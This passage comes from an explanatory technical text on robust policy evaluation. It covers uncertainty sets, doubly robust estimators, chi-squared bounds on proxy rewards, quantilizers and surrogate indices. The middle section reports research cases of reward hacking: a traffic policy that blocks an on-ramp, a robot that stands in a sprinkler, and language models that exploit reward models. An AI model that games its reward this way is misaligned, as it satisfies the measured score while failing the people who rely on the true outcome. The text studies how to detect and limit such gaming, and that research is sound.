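and then search for the best α. Dividing by the sum of the weights matters more here than in ordinary evaluation. The weights should average 1, but in a finite sample they might average 0.9. If we divided by the number of records instead, then for very large α the first term of the formula would grow by about −log 0.9 = 0.105 for each unit of α, while the charge would grow by only δ = 0.1. The estimated robust value would be infinite.

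The method requires that the old policy had some chance of taking each action in every situation, and that its choice depended only on recorded information. Under these and some technical conditions, the error in the estimated robust value shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. However, having more records does not show whether the uncertainty set contains the deployment environment.

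Often the old policy's probabilities are unknown, and errors in estimating them pass directly into the weights. To deal with this, Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2022) also fit a model of the outcomes in *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*. In ordinary evaluation, a *doubly robust* estimate starts from the outcome model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. "Doubly robust" refers to errors in the estimated probabilities and the outcome model, not to changes in the environment.

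A doubly robust estimate can be accurate even when both of its models are somewhat wrong. Suppose an action's true success rate is 0.70 and the outcome model predicts 0.60. The old policy took the action 50% of the time, but the evaluators think it was 40%. Plain importance weighting gives (0.5/0.4) × 0.70 = 0.875, an error of 0.175. The doubly robust estimate is 0.60 + (0.5/0.4) × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.725. Its error is only 0.025, because the 25% error in the weights is multiplied by the 0.10 error in the outcome model.

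Estimating the robust value this way is harder because the outcome model has to predict exp(−Y/α), which is a different quantity for each α. Kallus and colleagues first make a rough estimate of the best α and then fit only two outcome models, both at that value. In their simulations, which had five actions and radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the doubly robust estimate had a smaller error than importance weighting once there were enough records. It could be less stable when there were few records, the probabilities were unknown and the radius was large.

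The gain was smaller when the estimates were used to choose a policy. At a radius of 0.1, the doubly robust method found policies whose robust value was about 1% higher than that of policies found by importance weighting, and the advantage shrank as the radius grew. Its computing time also grows with the square of the number of records, while importance weighting's grows in proportion to that number. The paper suggests learning a policy with each method and using the doubly robust estimate to choose between the two.

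Recent work extends these methods to other kinds of decisions. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) combines doubly robust estimation with worst-case evaluation to set prices from past sales. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Continuous Treatment with Observational Data* (2025) adapts importance weighting to actions on a continuous scale, such as doses, where two policies almost never choose exactly the same action.

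Policies that act over many steps are harder to evaluate, because the weight of a record is the product of the weights at every step. If the old policy had a one-half chance of matching the new one at each step, only one record in 1,024 would match for all ten steps, and that record would get a weight of 1,024. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this product. They weight each state by how often the new policy would visit it compared with the old one. Their uncertainty sets allow for both limited records and a changed environment.

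In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) build an uncertainty set from the theory of how likely a long record is to misrepresent the process that produced it. They prove that their bound on a new policy's average reward is the least conservative possible, in a precise statistical sense. The set covers only the error from having limited records of one environment, so a later change in the environment would need a separate allowance.

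### The Michigan voting data

Blanchet and colleagues tested their method on data from an experiment with 180,002 Michigan voters before the August 2006 primary election. Each household had a 10/18 chance of receiving no letter and a 2/18 chance of receiving each of four letters. The mildest letter appealed to civic duty, and the strongest told people that their neighbours would learn whether they had voted. The reward was 1 for voting and 0 for not voting, minus a penalty that ranged from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest letter. These penalties were close to average turnout under each action, so no action was much better than the others on average.

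The researchers held out each of the 101 cities in turn, learned a small decision tree from the rest, and estimated the tree's average reward in the held-out city. The table shows how the estimates varied across cities.

| Policy | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.099 | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 |
| Robust, δ = 0.1 | 0.099 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
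| Robust, δ = 0.2 | 0.090 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 |
| Robust, δ = 0.3 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 |
| Robust, δ = 0.4 | 0.086 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 |

The robust policies did better in the worst cities. Their average over all cities was close to the ordinary policy's 0.039, and slightly higher at δ = 0.1.

Some of the improvement in the worst cities may come from the scoring method, which gives a weight of 9 to each voter who received a particular letter and 1.8 to each voter who received none. In a city with 100 recorded voters, the estimate for a policy that sends everyone the same letter would have a standard error of about 0.14, compared with 0.06 for a policy that sends no letters. The example tree that Blanchet and colleagues show for δ = 0.4 sends most voters no letter. The estimates for such a policy would vary less from city to city even if it were no better in any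 of them.

### Cases that never occurred in development

A KL set excludes any environment containing a situation that never occurred in development, because the density ratio for that situation is infinite, and so is the divergence. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (Shen, Xu and Zavlanos, 2023) gives the example of two groups of patients whose ages differ only in that one group includes 55-year-olds and the other 60-year-olds. The groups are nearly identical, but the KL divergence between them is infinite.

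*Externally Valid Policy Choice* (Adjaho and Christensen, 2022) instead uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on both how much probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other and how far it has to move. The paper illustrates the difference from the KL divergence with a programme that pays families to keep children in school. In the experiment, 80% of pupils live 2 miles from school, 10% live 1 mile away and 10% live 10 miles away. In one possible target country, 80% live 1 mile away, and in another, 80% live 10 miles away. In both countries, the remaining pupils are split equally between the other two distances. The KL divergence from the experiment is 1.456 for both countries, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.7 miles for the first and 5.6 miles for the second. If the experiment had included no pupils who lived 10 miles away, both KL divergences would be infinite,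 but both Wasserstein distances would still be finite.

This flexibility requires more computation, because for every recorded case the evaluator has to search for the most damaging case it could turn into, taking account of the distance between the two. Shen and colleagues reduce the computation by smoothing this search.

Someone also has to choose how to measure distance. Miles are a natural measure for school journeys, but it is unclear how far a routine refund request is from a legal complaint. When characteristics have different units, Adjaho and Christensen recommend a scale based on how much each characteristic varies and on the spread of untreated outcomes.

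Even with a good distance measure, the evaluator needs to know how the policy would do in the new situation. Shen and colleagues' guarantee assumes a known, finite list of situations, all of which had some chance of appearing in development. A Wasserstein set can contain a situation that the data do not cover, but the policy's outcome there has to come from a model or an assumption.

### Shifts in cases and shifts in outcomes

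A set that covers every kind of change can be needlessly pessimistic. KL divergence has two parts, one for the mix of cases and one for the outcomes given each case, so a set that limits only their sum includes environments that use the whole radius on either part. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators should assume the worst case only for changes in outcomes given each case, because they can often observe the new cases and correct for covariate shift by reweighting, as with the employment data from West Virginia.

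How much keeping the mix of requests fixed helps depends on the data. For the company's policy A in development, a joint set with radius 0.1 gives a robust value of 0.555. A set that fixes the mix and allows a divergence of 0.1 in the outcomes for each kind of request gives 0.564, which is only slightly better.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits*, also consider joint KL sets too conservative. They assume only the mix of cases and the policy change, and they train the outcome model to fall back on a preset prediction where the old records provide little information about the new cases. When both the cases and the policy changed, their estimates beat the standard ones in 72% of the conditions they tested. The method's caution depends on the preset prediction, because a high one would make unfamiliar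 cases look good.

*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) uses doubly robust estimates to find the policy with the best worst case when the mix of cases changes. The method can limit that change with KL or chi-squared sets, or with sets based on CVaR (conditional value at risk), which cap how much more common any case can become. If no case can become more than five times as common, the robust value is the average over the worst fifth of cases. Another version lets only the proportions of known subgroups change. In tests with partly simulated data based on a Californian welfare-to-work programme, the robust policies did better than ordinary ones when the training and test counties differed, and about as well when they did not.

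Mandal also proves that the method can need less data when few people have a treatment effect close to zero. The shortfall from the best robust policy normally shrinks as n^(−1/2), but under this condition it can shrink almost as fast as 1/n. The condition helps because mistakes about whom to treat are most likely for people whom the treatment affects little.

### When the ordinary choice is already robust

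If only outcomes can change, robust evaluation may leave the choice of policy the same. Adjaho and Christensen study policies that either treat or don't treat each kind of person. They keep people's characteristics fixed and let the distribution of outcomes move by a Wasserstein distance of at most ε. For every policy, they find that

robust value = ordinary value − ε.

In the worst case, each person's outcome under the policy falls by ε, whether or not they are treated. Every policy loses the same amount, so the policy with the highest ordinary value also has the highest robust value. Subtracting ε assumes that outcomes have no lower limit. If they have one, the robust value can't fall below it.

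The equal penalty also depends on assigning a single action to each kind of person. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) finds that choosing at random between two actions loses only half as much in a similar worst case. Suppose a treatment seems to improve the outcome by 2 points, but outcomes could shift by 5. At worst, treating everyone leaves the average outcome 3 points below the untreated average. Treating a random half leaves it at most 1.5 points below, because the average gain is 1 and the penalty is 2.5.

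The ranking can also change if people's characteristics shift along with their outcomes. Suppose the treatment improves a person's outcome by 10, and that person is 1 unit inside the boundary of the treated group. Moving them across the boundary uses 1 unit of distance and lowers their outcome by 10, whereas using the same distance to lower their outcome directly reduces it by only 1. A policy is therefore fragile if many people for whom the treatment has a large effect are close to its boundary.

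Adjaho and Christensen applied worst-case evaluation to a business training programme for women who ran small firms in rural Kenya. Among 2,009 firms, the training raised profits by an average of 157 shillings after one year. The best ordinary policy trained the 98% of firms with baseline profits between 40 and 3,034 shillings. When they allowed a distance of just 1 shilling, training every firm had a much better worst case than this policy. At a distance of 25, the ordinary policy's worst-case value was more than 100 shillings below its value in the experiment, because many firms near the upper boundary had large individual effects. These effects are partly a guess, since each firm's profit is known only with training or only without it. The figures assume that the firms that would do best without training would also do best with it. Under the opposite assumption, the worst-case value fell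 even faster.

### Choosing the radius

Past shifts are the most direct evidence for a radius. Blanchet and colleagues repeatedly split the Michigan training cities into sets of 20% and 80% and estimated the KL divergence between them. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2. They had to group birth years first, because a year that appeared in only one set could have made the divergence infinite. A figure of 0.2 probably understates the radius they needed, because they tested each policy in a single city, and pooling many cities averages out some of the differences between them.

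To choose ε for the Kenyan firms, Adjaho and Christensen used the change in untreated profits over time. Average profits rose from 1,467 to 1,493 shillings in two years, or 13 a year, so a government that acted four years after the experiment might choose ε = 50. This value is easy to interpret because, in their framework, ε is also the most that the average treatment effect can change. But a steady average can hide changes that offset each other, and untreated profits don't show whether the training has become less useful.

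A decision maker can also treat robustness as insurance. Blanchet and colleagues suggest calculating the best achievable robust value at each radius and choosing the largest radius at which the reduction in that value is acceptable. This doesn't require an estimate of how large a shift to expect. A decision maker can instead find the radius at which a policy stops being acceptable. The ordinary Kenyan policy, for example, still beat training nobody up to a distance of about 70 shillings. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) warns that a radius chosen by a rule of thumb gives no high-probability guarantee for the true distribution, even though the calculation is still correct for every distribution in the set.

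Too large a radius makes every policy look alike. The table shows robust success rates for three policies under KL sets.

| Radius δ | Succeeds 90% of the time in development | 80% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 12% |
| 1 | 31% | 14% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 2.5, the set includes an environment in which even the best policy always fails. Kallus and colleagues note that every policy's robust value approaches the lowest possible reward as the radius grows. The analysis in the 2026 pricing paper requires each policy's worst-case revenue to be above zero, since otherwise the worst case is a market where nobody buys anything. A large radius that excludes such total failures can still favour whichever action's outcomes vary least, as it did with the Michigan letters.

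### The worst case for policies A and B

Suppose the invented company expects between 10% and 50% of its requests to be hard. Both of its policies do worse on hard requests, by both the judge's scores and true outcomes, so the worst mix for each is 50% hard requests. The KL divergence of the 50% mix from the 10% mix is 0.51. For comparison, the last row of the table allows any change in requests and results within a KL divergence of 0.51.

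| Uncertainty set | A: score | B: score | A: true outcome | B: true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development only | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.746 |
| 10% to 50% hard requests | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Any change within KL radius 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

A still has the higher worst-case score, 0.75 to 0.71, but B has the better worst-case true outcome, 0.69 to 0.60. The company could choose exactly the right set, calculate the minimum without error and still release the wrong policy. The minimum covers changes in the requests but not the judge's errors in scoring them, so it can be a robust estimate of the proxy without being a robust estimate of the outcome.

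Evaluating policies on true outcomes is not enough either if the set is too general. In the last row, A stays ahead on both measures. With pass-or-fail results, the robust value over a joint KL set depends only on the success rate in development, so using that set can't reverse the ranking at any radius. Evaluation over a KL set that changes only the mix of requests would rank B above A on true outcomes at any radius above 0.014, because the share of hard requests could then exceed 15%, the point at which B overtakes A.

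The company might try to correct the scores by subtracting an allowance for the judge's errors. When half the requests are hard, the judge overrates A by 0.15 and B by 0.02. Subtracting 0.15 from both scores gives valid lower bounds of 0.60 for A and 0.56 for B, but A still comes first. Both policies receive the same penalty, as in Adjaho and Christensen's result, and they count a gap between the measured and desired outcomes as a kind of outcome shift. To choose B, the company would need a separate allowance for each policy, which would require checking some of each policy's answers to hard requests.

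## How far can behaviour move before a proxy score stops being informative?

A correlation between a proxy and the true outcome describes only the behaviour it was measured on. In ordinary traffic, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy to raise average speed in a traffic simulator where it controlled a few of the cars. The policy stopped a car on a motorway on-ramp, so traffic on the motorway sped up while the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the correlation measured in human driving did not reflect it.

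Laidlaw and colleagues derive a limit on how misleading a proxy can be. The limit depends on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward under familiar behaviour and on how far the new behaviour departs from the familiar behaviour. The familiar behaviour comes from a *base policy*, such as human driving or a language model before it is trained on a reward. A policy's *occupancy measure*, written μ, is the share of time the policy spends taking each action in each state. These shares are the coordinates in Karwowski and colleagues' geometry.

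A proxy is *r-correlated* if its reward and the true reward have a correlation of r > 0 over the state-action pairs in the base policy's occupancy measure. The two rewards may differ by any amount on pairs the base policy never visits.

### The chi-squared bound

Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and call them S (proxy) and Y (true). Then split the proxy into two parts:

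S = r·Y + e.

Under the base policy, the remainder e has mean 0, no correlation with Y and a variance of 1 − r². Under a new policy, the average of S is the proxy gain g, and the average of Y is the true gain. Taking averages on both sides and rearranging gives

true gain = (g − average of e) / r.

The proxy misleads to the extent that the new policy raises the average of e. Let L be the density ratio, the new policy's μ divided by the base policy's. Because e averages zero under the base policy, its average under the new policy equals the base policy's average of (L − 1)·e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. For e, the root-mean-square is √(1 − r²). For L − 1, it is the square root of the chi-squared divergence,

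χ² = E_base[(L − 1)²].

Therefore

true gain ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

With r = 0.8, √(1 − r²) is 0.6. The table shows the guaranteed true gain for a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation. The last column uses a tighter bound from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026).

| Chi-squared divergence | Guaranteed true gain | Tighter bound |
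|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.50 | +0.80 |
| 2 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| 2.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 9 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Every row has the same proxy gain. A policy that achieves it with a small change in behaviour has certainly improved, but one that needs a large change may have done harm.

A weaker correlation gives a weaker guarantee despite the division by r, because the proxy gain can never exceed √χ². At a divergence of 1, the best possible guarantee from the first bound is 0.50 for r = 0.8 but only 0.27 for r = 0.5.

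We can get the tighter bound by splitting the true reward instead, into r times the proxy and a remainder. Part of the change in behaviour went into raising the proxy, and only the rest can affect this remainder. The result is

true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²).

At a divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 1 accounts for the whole change, so the true gain is exactly 0.80. Both bounds reach zero at χ² = g²/(1 − r²).

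### The same bound in a changed environment

Laidlaw and colleagues state their theorem for two policies in one environment, but the proof only compares two distributions over states and actions. The bound should therefore also apply when a change in the environment alters how often situations arise, provided that the proxy and true rewards remain the same functions of state and action, though they did not test this.

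The invented company could use it to compare policies A and B, taking each policy's behaviour in development as its own base. When hard requests rise from 10% to 50%, χ² is 0.4²/0.1 + 0.4²/0.9 = 1.78. If the judge never fails an answer that solved the problem, its marks have a correlation of 0.92 with the truth for A and 0.99 for B. Both scores fall by 0.04 in deployment, which for A is 0.098 standard deviations. The bound for A's change in true outcome is

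(−0.098 − 0.398 × 1.333) / 0.917 = −0.685 standard deviations,

or −0.29 in success rate.

| | True outcome in development | Guaranteed in deployment | Actual in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Policy B | 0.746 | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Each policy now has its own allowance for the judge's errors, so the guarantees can rank B first, which the worst-case scores could not do. The company needs true outcomes only from development. If it checked a thousand answers from each policy, it would find about 30 wrong marks for A and 4 for B, which is enough to tell the two correlations apart.

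The bound gives no protection when a new policy reaches situations that never occurred under the base policy, because χ² divergence is then infinite, as is KL divergence. Liu and colleagues point out that the true reward in such situations could be arbitrarily bad without affecting the correlation. The robot's first encounter with lava is an example.

Concept shift is more dangerous because the formula still produces a number. If the company rewrites its refund rules, the true reward function changes, and the old correlation is no evidence about the new function. Broad categories can also hide part of the shift. The figure of 1.78 assumes that hard requests in deployment are like hard requests in development, and any change within the category would raise the divergence.

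### Results in five environments

The bound suggests training a policy to maximise

proxy reward − λ·√χ², with λ = σ·√(1 − r²),

where σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy. Nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly in a large environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. Its output estimates the density ratio.

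They tried the method in five environments where the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy:

- In traffic, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed.
- In a simulated pandemic, the policy sets lockdown rules, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- In glucose control, the policy gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
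- In language-model feedback, a small reward model is the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the truth.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | KL penalty on actions | Trained on true reward |
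|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −1.33 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −12.20 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −73.4 | −43.4 |
| Language-model feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | 16.81 | not run |
| Tomato grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 6.33 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone made every policy worse than its base policy. With the chi-squared penalty, every policy improved on its base, although in the pandemic the improvement was only about a tenth of that from training on the true reward.

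These results use the best penalty weight, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody could do this in practice. The choice of weight matters a great deal. In traffic, a quarter of the best weight gave −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In glucose control, five times the best weight gave −113.3, well below the base policy. In theory, a heavy penalty should keep a policy close to its base, so errors in estimating the density ratio or in training probably caused that failure.

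The "true" reward in the language-model row is a larger reward model, which is still a proxy, though a better one. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on it because they found that a policy could exploit it too.

### Why small changes in action can have large effects

Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a related penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the learned reward minus β times the KL divergence of the new model's answers from the original model's.

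This penalty compares what two policies do in the same situation, not which situations they reach. Suppose the base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of taking an action that puts it in a bad state permanently, and a new policy has a 1% chance. The KL divergence between their choices at any step is only 0.014. But after 300 steps, the new policy has a 95% chance of being in the bad state, compared with 26% for the base policy.

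In glucose control, too, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy each time looked almost the same action by action, but its patients' typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove more generally that, for a very broad class of penalties on action choices, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy improves the penalised score and lowers the true reward.

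The two kinds of divergence are equal for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one answer, because its answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. They differ when a model holds a long conversation or uses tools, because its early actions then affect what it faces later.

### KL and chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the new policy's behaviour, while chi-squared averages the ratio and then subtracts one. Because of the logarithm, KL increases much less than chi-squared when rare behaviour becomes common. The table compares two changes with the same KL divergence.

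| Change in one kind of behaviour | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% of the time to 24% | 0.082 | 0.22 |
| From one in a million to 1% | 0.082 | 100 |

The second change is far more dangerous when all we know about a proxy is its correlation. With r = 0.8, the remainder e has a variance of 0.36. A behaviour that occurs once in a million times could account for all of that variance if its error were 600 standard deviations, because 600² divided by a million is 0.36. A policy that chose this behaviour 1% of the time would gain about 6 standard deviations on the proxy from error alone, whereas error could add at most 0.6 × √0.22, or 0.28, under the first change. Rare, large errors like this one are the heavy-tailed errors that made strict selection fail earlier.

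Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment fits this account. They had another model compare the trained models' answers with those of the original. The models trained with a chi-squared penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons in all five runs, with a median of 52.8%. The models trained with a KL penalty had a slightly lower median, 51.5%, but one of them won only 11.9%.

Chi-squared is both safer and harder to estimate because a few enormous ratios can dominate it. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues cap the penalty in any one state and drop the highest and lowest 1% of ratios when they estimate the divergence. In the second row of the table, dropping those ratios would remove nearly all of the 100. The trimmed estimate can still guide training, but using it in the bound would give a false guarantee.

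Liu and colleagues found that the original method also undertrained the network that estimates the ratios, so policies still visited places the base policy never had. Training the network more reduced these visits. But their upper bound on the estimation error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many samples.

### Quantilizers

A simpler way to limit the change in behaviour is to use a *quantilizer*, which ranks the base policy's actions by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the base policy takes each action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, proposed this method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

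A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of a base policy's actions, ranked by proxy score. This makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as before, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. Suppose one in 10,000 of an assistant's ordinary answers would cause serious harm, and the proxy gives those answers its highest scores. A system that always picks the top-scoring answer would cause harm every time. A quantilizer would cause harm at most once in 1,000 answers with q = 0.1, and at most once in 100 with q = 0.01. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, where the risk is low even if nobody knows which apple is rotten.

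A quantilizer's chi-squared divergence is 1/q − 1, because the density ratio is 1/q for the selected actions and 0 for the rest. We can therefore apply Laidlaw and colleagues' bound to it. For the table, we assume a single decision, a proxy with r = 0.8 and normally distributed proxy scores. The last column gives the true gain if the true reward is jointly normal with the proxy.

| Fraction sampled | Harm multiplied by at most | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if jointly normal |
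|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 2 | 0.80 | +0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top 30% | 3.3 | 1.16 | +0.30 | 0.93 |
| Top 10% | 10 | 1.76 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 2.67 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

The guarantee is strongest when the quantilizer samples from about the top third, and it is gone by the top 10%. If the rewards are jointly normal, sampling from the top third yields less than half the gain of sampling from the top 1%. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether that caution was necessary.

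Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, treats the true reward as the proxy plus a hidden part and shows when the harm guarantee holds. Suppose the hidden part is never positive and lowers the base policy's average true reward by k. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q of the base policy's actions, ranked by proxy score, then loses at most k/q to the hidden part, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the hidden part can also be a large benefit, the base policy may look harmless on average only because its benefits offset its harms. Selecting by proxy score could then keep the harms and drop the benefits, so the quantilizer has no guarantee. If there is a known limit to how bad the hidden part can be, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base policy or fully optimising the proxy, never from something in between.

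Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three games. They did better on the true reward than policies trained to maximise the proxy. However, a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of all the human play only in Hopper, where a simulated one-legged robot should travel far without falling. That quantilizer used the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these was pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The pinball quantilizers had to learn from a limited set of recorded games, so they only approximated the method in the theorem.

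Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% at each of five steps can make a sequence of actions 10⁵ times as likely as under the base policy. Sampling whole sequences from the top 10% would limit the increase to a factor of 10, but it would require ranking complete plans.

### The price of staying close

Using the chi-squared bound requires knowing r, and an error in r can change the bound's sign. With a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 2, the true gain is at least 0.43 if r is 0.9. If r is actually 0.5, the bound is −0.45, which doesn't rule out a loss.

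For a learned reward, a test on the base policy's behaviour can give a lower limit on r. Laidlaw and colleagues show that r is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance. This test requires a sample of true rewards. Liu and colleagues say that without one, there is no principled way to choose r. They picked the value whose policy had the best worst-case reward, which was 0.3 for traffic, 0.9 for glucose control and 0.4 for the tomato grid world. In all three environments, Laidlaw and colleagues' best penalty weight was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which corresponds to an r of about 0.98 in their formula. The two methods use r somewhat differently, but values ranging from 0.3 to 0.98 give a developer little guidance on which to choose.

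Even a correct r may not guarantee any improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards, but no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted base policy comes from. If the base policy is poor, good behaviour is far from it and may be penalised as heavily as cheating.

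In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) trained three policies in each of four grid worlds: a safe starting policy, one that exploited the proxy and one that learned from the true reward. They then looked for a penalty weight that would rank the policy trained on the true reward above the other two. They repeated this for ten training runs, with KL and chi-squared penalties and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. In 9 of the 16 combinations of world, penalty and randomness, no weight worked for any run. Those 9 included all four combinations in a world where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks appear more valuable than diamonds.

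Opryshko and colleagues were arguing for a rival method, which screens each new experience before the policy learns from it and needs initial data free of cheating. Their test compared only three policies per run, so a penalty might still have led to another policy that improved on the starting point. The failures they reported included a tomato-watering world, where at most 30% of runs had a suitable penalty weight, but Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty did very well in a similar world. The base policy may explain part of the difference. Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs on the true reward and then made it act randomly 10% of the time, so it was already close to good behaviour.

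*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimises when it acts, as a quantilizer does, would significantly reduce performance, because the limit restricts useful plans along with harmful ones. The paper expresses doubt that the added safety would justify this loss, but it is judging highly capable general systems. For a narrow policy with a good base and a measured r, as in the company's case, the added safety could justify the lost performance.

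## What can be done when the real outcome arrives too late?

A job-training programme may aim to raise people's earnings nine years later, but a government deciding whether to expand it can't wait that long. Companies that test website changes have a similar problem, because most of their experiments last two weeks or less but they care about effects over months or years.

In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) predict the late outcome from several early ones by combining two datasets. The first comes from the experiment and records who received the treatment and what happened in the short term. The second is older and contains the same short-term measurements and the long-term outcome, but doesn't have to show who was treated.

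1. In the older records, estimate the average long-term outcome Y for people with short-term results s and background characteristics x. This prediction, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x], is the *surrogate index*.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's.

The first step is *calibration*, which means using cases where both the proxy score and the true outcome are known to learn what outcome to expect at each score. Suppose that in a school district's past records, each extra point in maths goes with a graduation rate 0.6 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a rate 0.4 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 3, the predicted effect on graduation is 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.2 percentage points. The data determine how much each test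 counts, so nobody has to judge which matters more.

According to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), practitioners sometimes use "surrogate index" more loosely to mean any formula that turns short-term effects into a long-term estimate, even one that just multiplies a single short-term effect by a conversion factor.

### Surrogacy and comparability

If the experiment is properly randomised, the method needs two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* is Prentice's criterion applied to the whole set of short-term measurements. Once these and a person's characteristics are known, knowing whether the person was treated must not change the long-term forecast. *Comparability* means that people with the same short-term results and characteristics have the same long-term outcomes in the experiment as in the older records. The older records must also include every combination of results and characteristics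 that occurs in the experiment.

A change in the environment breaks comparability if it changes the expected outcome for people with the same s and x, which is called concept shift. If it only makes some combinations of s and x more common, the index remains correct. Surrogacy can fail even when the environment stays the same, because it concerns differences between treated and untreated people within the experiment.

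The invented company could run into both problems. Suppose it learns an index from the judge's marks on policy A in development. If the index uses only the mark, comparability fails, because a pass for A is less likely to mean a solved problem in deployment. Including the kind of request in the index fixes this. A pass on a routine request always meant a solved problem, and a pass on a hard one meant a solved problem in 0.40/0.70 = 57% of cases. With half the requests hard, the index correctly forecasts 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.60 for A.

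For policy B, the same index forecasts 0.57, but B's value is 0.69. When B passes on a hard request, the problem is solved 94% of the time, so the chance of a solved problem still depends on the policy after we know the mark and the kind of request, which violates surrogacy. Pooling both policies' records would not correct the ranking. A passes more often than B on both kinds of request, so any index that scores a pass above a fail ranks A first.

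Athey and colleagues prove that the assumptions cannot be tested with the two sets of data, because neither set contains both the treatment and the long-term outcome. They recommend using several short-term measurements. Suppose past advertisements were informative, and people who clicked on them often went on to buy. A clickbait advertisement would get more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so an index based only on clicks would forecast too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error but might not remove it.

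### Tests against known long-term results

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. They hid Riverside's long-term outcomes and learned the index from three other locations, Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego. Using only six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments, the index came close to the programme's measured effect on employment over nine years. The standard error was also 35% smaller than with the real outcomes, because the index leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the treatment. All four locations were in the same state and the same experiment, so comparability was more plausible than it would be for a new programme decades later.

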